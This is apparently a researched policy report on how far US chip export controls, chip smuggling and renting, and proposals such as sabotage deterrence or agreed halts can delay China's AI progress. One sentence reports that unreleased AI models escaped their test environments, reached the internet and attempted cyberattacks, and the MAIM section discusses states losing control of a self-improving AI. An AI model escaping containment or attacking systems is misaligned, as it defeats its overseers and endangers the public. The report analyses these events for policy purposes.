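The 2.7 percent figure is the weakest of these, because a percentage gap in scores does not correspond to a fixed length of time. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8 percent below the leader on Raschka's index, a lag of three months. In 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 6 percent below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index, a lag of more than seven months.

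Raschka's sequence is better evidence, but it measures each model on the day its weights came out, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that an American model had reached on September 1. It was 52 days behind when it went on sale on October 23, 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The gap will therefore tend to look as if it is closing when measured soon after a Chinese release, and widening when measured just before one.

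Moonshot's forecast therefore matters for the lag. Suppose that the best Chinese model is always 52 days behind the frontier when it is released. If a new one appears every six months, the lag grows to nearly eight months just before each release and averages a little under five. If a new one appears only every 12 months, the lag grows to nearly 14 months and averages almost eight, about three months more than on the faster schedule. This assumes that no other Chinese company fills the gap, though several would try. It also assumes that Moonshot's next model would be as close to the frontier as its last, but a company short of compute might release a model that is both late and further behind.

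McGuire's view that the gap is widening and Raschka's view that it is closing may both be right, because McGuire measures chips and Raschka measures models. The chip gap has probably been widening while the model gap has narrowed, at least on public tests. If compute still matters as much as the formula assumes, the model gap should eventually follow the chip gap, and the next few Chinese releases will test that. If Chinese models stay within a few months of the leaders through 2027 with no large new supply of chips, the controls must be causing less delay than their supporters think. Even then, copying could explain some of the closeness, and American companies are trying to stop it.

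## Have chip controls driven evasion and domestic chipmaking?

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese AI companies get 24 percent of their compute from American chips rented abroad and 22 percent from smuggled ones (reported in Korean by 정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). The controls caused most of this renting and smuggling, because a company that could buy the chips openly would have no reason to smuggle them and less reason to rent them. It is harder to tell whether the controls also sped up China's own chipmaking, because the Chinese government had been funding it since long before 2022.

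### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Analysts use the H100, a 2022 chip, as a unit for adding up chips of different strengths. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for doubtful allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers on China's grey market by the chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000.

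This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both results depend on guesses. The count of missing chips assumes that reporters and the authorities have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Many of the dealer count's assumptions come from CNAS (2025), whose median estimate was 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024.

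Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips in the allegations:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifically says that $510 million worth arrived.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws.

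Trade records give some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on servers like those in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents passed through Malaysia alone. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. That is far too few chips to train a leading AI model, but enough for some military research.

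Smuggling also rose and fell as the rules tightened and loosened. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips in about three months, according to the *Financial Times*. Grey-market demand seemed to ease when the United States relaxed the restriction that summer.

### Renting chips abroad

American controls covered shipments of chips, so until November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips legally in another country. Renting was illegal if the company hid its identity behind a shell company, or if it rented controlled chips without permission while on the Entity List, a US blacklist of companies that need a licence to buy American technology.

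Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* describes a common compromise in which Chinese companies train their models abroad and run them for users on chips at home. Data centre capacity under contract in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. According to the Carnegie Endowment, large cloud companies were investing over $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years.

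Renting increased at about the same time as smuggling. TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, steadily moved the training of their newest models to Southeast Asia after the April 2025 restrictions. Both companies have many customers in the region, so they would have rented some capacity there anyway.

IFP expected the rented share to keep growing. It projected that, if existing trends continued, China's total would rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million, or about a third of the total. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) adds that American-designed chips would still supply about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027. IFP wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress how much these routes matter, but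 Chinese companies' reactions when Washington moved against renting suggest that it was roughly right.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule on November 16, 2026. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which aims to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

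Under a US rule summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, and an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between linked sites. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences now, unless the buyer is an American company.

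On November 18, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The next day, Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans to expand data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the effects. Neither company said how long any delay would last. Lau had little reason to exaggerate bad news to investors, so his statement is fairly good evidence that rented chips mattered for training.

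Suppliers reacted almost immediately. 정 reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Damac, a Dubai company that had supplied Alibaba with Nvidia compute, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. The Beijing company Z.ai was having trouble with GLM-5.5, a model it had planned to release that month.

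The rule has at least two weaknesses. A data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence risks restrictions on future exports, which matters less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs. The rule also conditionally exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all run such businesses, and chips that recommend videos can also train language models. Enforcing the exemption will take inspectors, and the United States expected to have only 20 export control officers abroad by the end of 2026, up from eight a year earlier.

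A gap in American policy also accounts for some of the rented capacity. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would drop a Biden-era rule limiting chip sales worldwide, but did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

### How much time evasion recovered

The formula that converts a compute gap into a lag also gives a rough estimate of how much rented and smuggled chips have helped China. If China lost a share s of its compute, its lag would grow by ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln g years, where g is the factor by which frontier compute grows each year. The table uses g = 4.2, and then g = 12.6 to allow for better methods that spread to both sides.

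| Compute that China loses | Share (s) | Extra lag, g = 4.2 | Extra lag, g = 12.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips, end of 2026 | 24% | 2 months | 1 month |
| Rented chips, end of 2027 (forecast) | 32% | 3 months | 2 months |
| Rented and smuggled chips, end of 2026 | 46% | 5 months | 3 months |

So evasion and renting have probably shortened China's lag by three to five months. The figures for renting are probably too low for the best models, because companies use rented chips mainly for training. If rented chips were half of China's training compute, losing them would add three to six months to the lag.

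Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that firmly enforcing controls against renting and smuggling, and ending licences for Nvidia's H200, would double the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from six to twelve. By the same formula, this doubling also amounts to three to six months.

### Chinese chipmaking before and after October 2022

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access to technology in the short term but are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent and unified drive for independence. The timing of events supports only part of this conclusion.

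| | Before October 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund | 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 | 344 billion yuan in 2024 |
| Yearly spending on chipmaking equipment | $13 billion in 2019, $30 billion in 2021 | $37 billion in 2023, $50 billion in 2024 |
| SMIC, the main foundry | 7-nanometre chips on sale by July 2022 | more 7-nanometre capacity |
| Huawei | first Ascend AI chips for data centres, 2019 | Ascend 910C, with more planned |
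| CXMT, the main maker of working memory | first memory chips, 2019 | work on high-bandwidth memory |
| Alibaba | first AI chip, 2019 | Zhenwu V900, 2026 |

Every company in the table was working on the relevant technology before the October 2022 rules. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone that surprised American officials in 2023, doesn't show that the 2022 controls sped up domestic chipmaking, because SMIC had already sold a bitcoin-mining chip made on a 7-nanometre process. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the phone as an example of controls failing.

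The state fund did grow faster after the controls. Its second round was 47 percent larger than its first, and at that rate the third would have been about 300 billion yuan. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* puts the actual third round at $47.5 billion, which is about $6 billion (44 billion yuan) more than that projection. Two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the fund is only part of the state's support, but the comparison suggests that most of the third round was a continuation of earlier support. China's spending on chipmaking equipment grew faster before October 2022 than after, more than doubling between 2019 and 2021 and rising by about three-quarters between 2022 and 2024. In both periods, some of that spending was stockpiling by companies that expected a ban.

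These comparisons understate the total effect of American pressure, because it began before 2022. The United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for several months in 2018, put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and added SMIC in 2020. The fund's second round and the surge in equipment buying both came after the ban on ZTE. China's ambition to make its own chips is older than the ban, though. The government's Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 had a goal that press reports usually gave as 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. According to The Cipher Brief, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his network of over 2,000 companies was aiming for more than 70 percent by 2028. Martijn Rasser, a technology analyst quoted in the article, doesn't think the 2028 date is credible for the most advanced chips.

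The clearest signs that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking are in the goods they denied. Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy untried local machines while they could import better ones, and local equipment makers have since gained market share. In early 2025, spending on chip equipment rose by more than 53 percent even though China's total chip investment dipped. CXMT had started developing its own high-bandwidth memory by spring 2024, probably in part because it expected a ban, though Chinese companies could still buy the memory from South Korea until that December. Huawei has also brought forward the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, by three quarters to early 2027, though its earlier plan also dates from after the controls.

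### What still holds output back

The Cipher Brief cites congressional testimony that Huawei used shell companies to get about 2 million dies from TSMC in Taiwan. That would be enough for a million Ascend 910C chips, well above most estimates of Huawei's production for the whole of 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that the stock would run out within nine months. Huawei's chip output up to then therefore reflects evasion as well as domestic manufacturing.

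SMIC should be able to replace the Taiwanese dies. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. But the controls prevent SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that other foundries use for finer processes, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SMIC has to get similar results by repeating steps on older machines, which costs more and produces more defective chips.

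Memory remains the tighter limit, and China's greater effort has not yet overcome either shortage. CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory may not grow much before 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, the compute Huawei produces could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

### How Chinese firms responded

Several economists have tested whether the Entity List made Chinese firms more innovative. They usually use difference-in-differences, which compares how listed firms changed after listing with how unlisted firms changed over the same years. Because the United States listed firms at different times, a single event such as the pandemic is less likely to explain the result.

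Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, applied this method to companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Being put on the Entity List raised companies' patent applications and research spending, mainly at firms that faced strong competition and high costs. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that manufacturers' research intensity rose by 16.58 percent the year after they were put on the list, with larger effects at state-owned firms, and traced part of the increase to government subsidies.

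Both results show more effort, but not necessarily better chips. Research intensity is usually research spending divided by sales, so a firm whose sales fell by 14 percent would show about the same increase without spending any more. Subsidies can also reward companies for filing patents of little value. An analysis of worldwide patent records concluded instead that listing reduced both the number and the quality of a firm's patents.

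The United States lists firms partly because they are advancing quickly, so those firms might have raised their research spending anyway. The data of Zhang and colleagues end in 2022, just as the chip ban began, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the ban, which applied to the whole country.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares fields of technology instead of firms. In the fields that American restrictions covered, American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent relative to other fields, while applications from Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad. When American firms withhold inventions from China, Chinese firms have less to learn from, so the controls harm China in a way that a count of its own patents would miss.

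### Did the controls create a protected market?

Before the controls, Nvidia had around 90% of China's AI chip market, and Huawei and Alibaba had to persuade customers to switch to weaker chips with worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. The United States kept Nvidia out, which gave Chinese suppliers revenue, customers they could not have won by themselves, and engineers who had to fix the software. The Chinese suppliers of firms on the Entity List have also expanded and made more profit. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has long argued that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance, though Nvidia had a commercial interest in looser ones.

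China would probably have protected its chip market eventually, once its own chips were good enough, but the controls probably led it to do so sooner. It built the world's largest solar panel and battery industries without a foreign ban to push it. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and it later discouraged state-linked firms from buying the H200. But before October 2022 Beijing had let Nvidia dominate the market, and it turned down American chips only after three years of controls had shown that the supply was unreliable and had given Huawei time to improve its own chips.

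For now, protection from American competition adds little to Chinese chip output. Huawei can't supply all the chips Chinese companies want, or they would not rent and smuggle so many American ones. More customers don't help it make more chips while it is short of memory. Protection will matter more if the shortages of equipment and memory ease, because the revenue from these years will have paid for the next generation of chips.

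Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 show what depends on this. They give the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese companies.

| American policy | Chinese chipmaking stays weak | Chinese chipmaking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent chips from American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, strict controls would add about ten months to China's lag if its chipmaking stayed weak, and about four months if it succeeded. But if the strict controls caused that success, the United States would have five times China's compute under either policy, and by 2030 it would have gained nothing by tightening controls.

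## How much time could proposals to slow rival AI buy?

Even strictly enforced chip controls would probably add only months to China's lag in AI. People who think the first state with vastly superhuman AI could dominate all others have proposed stronger measures. Some want states to threaten to disable a rival's project, and others want a halt or cap that both sides agree to and can verify. Neither measure has a track record, so estimates of how much time they would buy have to rest on reasoning and comparison with nuclear programs.

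### Threatening to disable a rival's project

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction and set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state rushing to build it will either lose control of it or be able to dominate everyone else. Because both outcomes would be disastrous for rivals, they expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and states that anticipate this have little reason to start.

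Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this kind of standoff, because spying on AI companies and disrupting their work is fairly easy. They describe responses that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally military strikes on data centres, though they think strikes are probably unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

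*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if that made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. According to the paper, a state attempting this at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control.

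In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) hope deterrence will hold off destabilising AI projects "for some years", until states can move to arrangements they can verify. They compare it with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. That comparison is less encouraging than they suggest, because the strikes of June 2025 probably delayed a crude Iranian bomb by only about six months.

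### What an attack could delay

A large data centre is an easier target than Iran's Fordow plant. Hendrycks and colleagues say no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Lost AI chips would also be easier to replace than centrifuges. Iran had to make its own centrifuges, while AI developers can buy chips. Nvidia is forecast to produce 6.75 million AI chips in 2026, or more than 18,000 a day. An American developer that lost 100,000 chips would need less than a week of that output, if it could get to the front of the queue and find a building with enough power. A Chinese developer would need more than a month of Huawei's output, and the chips would be weaker. Either developer might avoid waiting for new chips by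 taking over data centres that were serving customers.

An attack on one site might delay a project by weeks or a few months. Delaying it by a year or more would probably require destroying much of a country's compute or cutting off its chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years, but the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, so blocking the supply could well lead to war.

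Bombs would not destroy what the developer had learned. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer can easily copy to another site. Developers also save copies during training, so they would lose only the work done since the last copy. Iran's stock of enriched uranium survived the 2025 strikes too, but Iran can't duplicate it. However, Iran might need only a few hundred advanced centrifuges to use its uranium, while a state would need a great many chips to get much use from a leading model.

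Governments have had little success at controlling things that are easy to copy. Sherman (2026) finds in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

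The largest AI projects are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja say frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to move underground easily, and Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily find undeclared ones. Research staff and smaller groups of chips are much easier to disperse. As methods improve, developers also need fewer chips to reach a given capability, so a project that satellites could find today might escape notice in a few years.

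The risk of retaliation is the biggest difference from the nuclear cases. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed their nuclear plants. The United States and China both have them, and each has data centres that the other could attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack even though China had no bomb yet, which is some reason to doubt that either government would now carry out a threat to attack the other's data centres.

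### The critics and the replies

Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither side can know enough. Inspectors at Natanz could count centrifuges and weigh uranium. Outsiders can estimate a rival's chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may leave no visible trace. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less infrastructure than American models. China's intelligence services, meanwhile, have at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models to watch.

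Arnold describes two mistakes the US government might make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might fail to notice a new type of model and let China win. A government that fears the second mistake may attack on weak evidence, and a rival that expects this may attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would carry these risks, and that inspections and clearly announced responses would reduce them. They are probably right that their scheme isn't the only source of danger. But the scheme needs good information from the start, and they expect the inspections that would provide it to come later, as a result of the threat.

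It is also hard to say what should trigger sabotage. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years, and that a vague threat can still deter. For instance, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Vagueness may matter more for AI, because companies are automating research gradually. Rhodium Group describes this automation as a spectrum and notes that AI companies have used AI for years on tasks such as writing code. A company could move from there to full automation without passing a point that outsiders would recognise.

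Wildeford also doubts the parallel with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney argue that retaliation would be less reliable and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the scheme works by stopping a project, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit. But sabotage can't deter a victim that doesn't realise it is under attack. Stuxnet's damage looked like ordinary breakage for a while, and Iran kept replacing its centrifuges.

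Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the objection most relevant to delay in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the American research institute RAND. They argue that a rival might ignore even a believable threat, because stopping its own project would leave it about as badly off as having the project destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should limit the threat to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, so that a rival could keep developing AI in other ways. They add that a rival that raced anyway would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. The first answer is a good one if outsiders can tell forbidden research from permitted research, but Arnold gives reasons to doubt that they can.

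The scheme might delay rivals by years without an attack if they believed the threat, but carrying it out might delay them by only a few months and would risk a war between nuclear powers.

Other RAND work tries to make an attack less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict and keep American progress from being disrupted. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. The rideout strategy conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to leave data centres exposed. The more easily a developer can recover, the less an attack delays it, and the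 less reason a rival has to attack.

### An agreed halt

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because without verification each side would assume that the other was continuing in secret. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful about verification, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

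*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the nuclear test ban talks. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three. That August they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and both kept testing underground. An AI agreement might similarly cap the largest training runs, which need huge data centres, and leave out research on better methods, which is much harder to see.

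A cap on large training runs could delay AI development by less time than the cap lasted. Suppose both countries stopped large runs for a year but kept making chips and improving their methods. At the recent rate of growth in compute, the first runs after the cap could be about four times as large as the last ones before it. Developers would have missed a year of experience with large models, but they might quickly make up much of the other lost progress. North Korea's 1994 freeze had a similar gap, since it held up plutonium production while secret work on uranium went ahead.

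A halt that both sides obey delays both and leaves the lag between them unchanged, so it is a poor bargain for the side that is behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Firm enforcement of chip controls could delay China by some months, which gives the threat some weight. But China would also have to believe that Washington would lift the pressure afterwards, and the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement gives it reason to doubt that.

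Support for slowing AI development grew in the autumn of 2026, after unreleased models at AI companies escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib note that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who favour tight controls think the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too.

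### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had held a dialogue on AI shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. At the end of the visit, they announced further talks "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House called the U.S.-China talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But the Chinese government's text still calls them the "AI Dialogue" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

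Neither version limits what either country may develop, so the agreement by itself does not slow AI development in either. The incident channel could prevent some of the false alarms that worry Arnold, if each government uses it to explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, days after the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. Trump said they had agreed that some guardrails were needed, but gave no details.

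### How falling costs close the window

Deterrence and agreed halts target a few powerful states. Governments also want to keep dangerous capabilities from a much larger number of smaller states, criminals and terrorists, which is difficult mainly because AI keeps getting cheaper.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), written for RAND, models how AI capabilities spread. Each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. Once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, which widens the gap between the number who want it and the number governments are willing to allow. Enforcement has to stop the rest, and it fails if that takes more effort than governments can sustain. Controls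 can therefore become less effective over time even if the rules stay the same.

Suppose that reproducing a capability costs $100 million today. Three hostile states would each pay up to $2 billion for it, and a hundred criminal groups would each pay up to $1 million. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the criminals can afford it in about 22 months. A control that makes it ten times as expensive doesn't stop the three states, which would still pay $1 billion. It delays the criminals by another 11 months. After that, officials have to watch 103 buyers instead of three.

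The 13-fold rate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study that measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall at about 47 percent a quarter. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year.

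In Sytsma's terms, if a control multiplies the cost by k and the cost falls by a factor of d each year, the delay is ln k / ln d years. The table uses Epoch AI's rate of decline and the slowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found.

| The control makes the capability | Time bought if the cost falls 5-fold a year | Time bought if it falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as expensive | 5 months | 3 months |
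| 10 times as expensive | 17 months | 11 months |
| 100 times as expensive | 34 months | 22 months |

Costs also fall more slowly as a capability ages. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first but, after two years, only 4.7-fold a year. Doubling the cost of a new capability would therefore delay rivals by about two months, and doubling the cost of an older one would delay them by more than five.

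These figures are less precise than they look, because both studies measure the cost of running a model, while Sytsma's cost is for acquiring the capability. The two costs are close for someone who downloads a published model and needs only chips to run it, but they can differ greatly for a state that has to train its own.

Sytsma finds that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, two of which policy can influence. Governments can make controls last longer by choosing kinds of enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

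### What is a delay worth?

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argues that the value of chip controls depends on how near superintelligence is. If it is only a few years away and needs the best American chips, delaying China for those years could give the United States a permanent advantage. If it is far off, the controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and give Chinese suppliers time to replace them. Brookings thought progress had plateaued, so it supported looser controls.

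The first part of the argument still holds, but the plateau did not happen. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising, and by December Rhodium Group was writing that fully automated AI research might be near.

Automated research could make even a short lead decisive. If it made progress ten times faster, for example, a developer that automated its research six months before a rival would gain five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival did the same. Each month of further delay to the rival would add another ten months' worth. The best Chinese models are now about three to eight months behind, so on this view a few extra months could matter a great deal.

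Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI speeds up AI research, could turn a small lead into a large one. Which side is right depends largely on how soon the faster progress would level off and how easily a rival could copy the results, and there is no good evidence on either yet. Rhodium Group sees this as the central dispute in American policy on technology controls. Anthropic and its allies think the United States has only months to use its compute advantage, while Jensen Huang and others regard automated research as another step in ordinary progress.

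A delay is also more valuable if governments and companies have a use for the time. AI companies could devote some of their lead to safety. If the leading American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, it could pause for up to six months without falling behind them, and each further month of Chinese delay would allow another month's pause. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends that Washington combine them with sustained investment in innovation at home.

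The usual proposal for countering misuse is to use the time to build defences. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Sytsma would focus on the other things a person needs to do harm with AI, which may stay scarce after the models are widely available. For example, someone trying to make a biological weapon might need custom-made DNA, and suppliers can screen orders for it.

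Some defences may take longer to put in place than the buffer lasts. Hendrycks and colleagues note that software such as the Chrome browser gets frequent security fixes, but the software that runs power grids and water plants can go without them for years or decades, sometimes because the company that wrote it no longer exists. Two years would be ample time to fix a browser, but protecting water plants in that time would probably mean replacing much of their old equipment, and that work would have to start well before the dangerous capability appeared.
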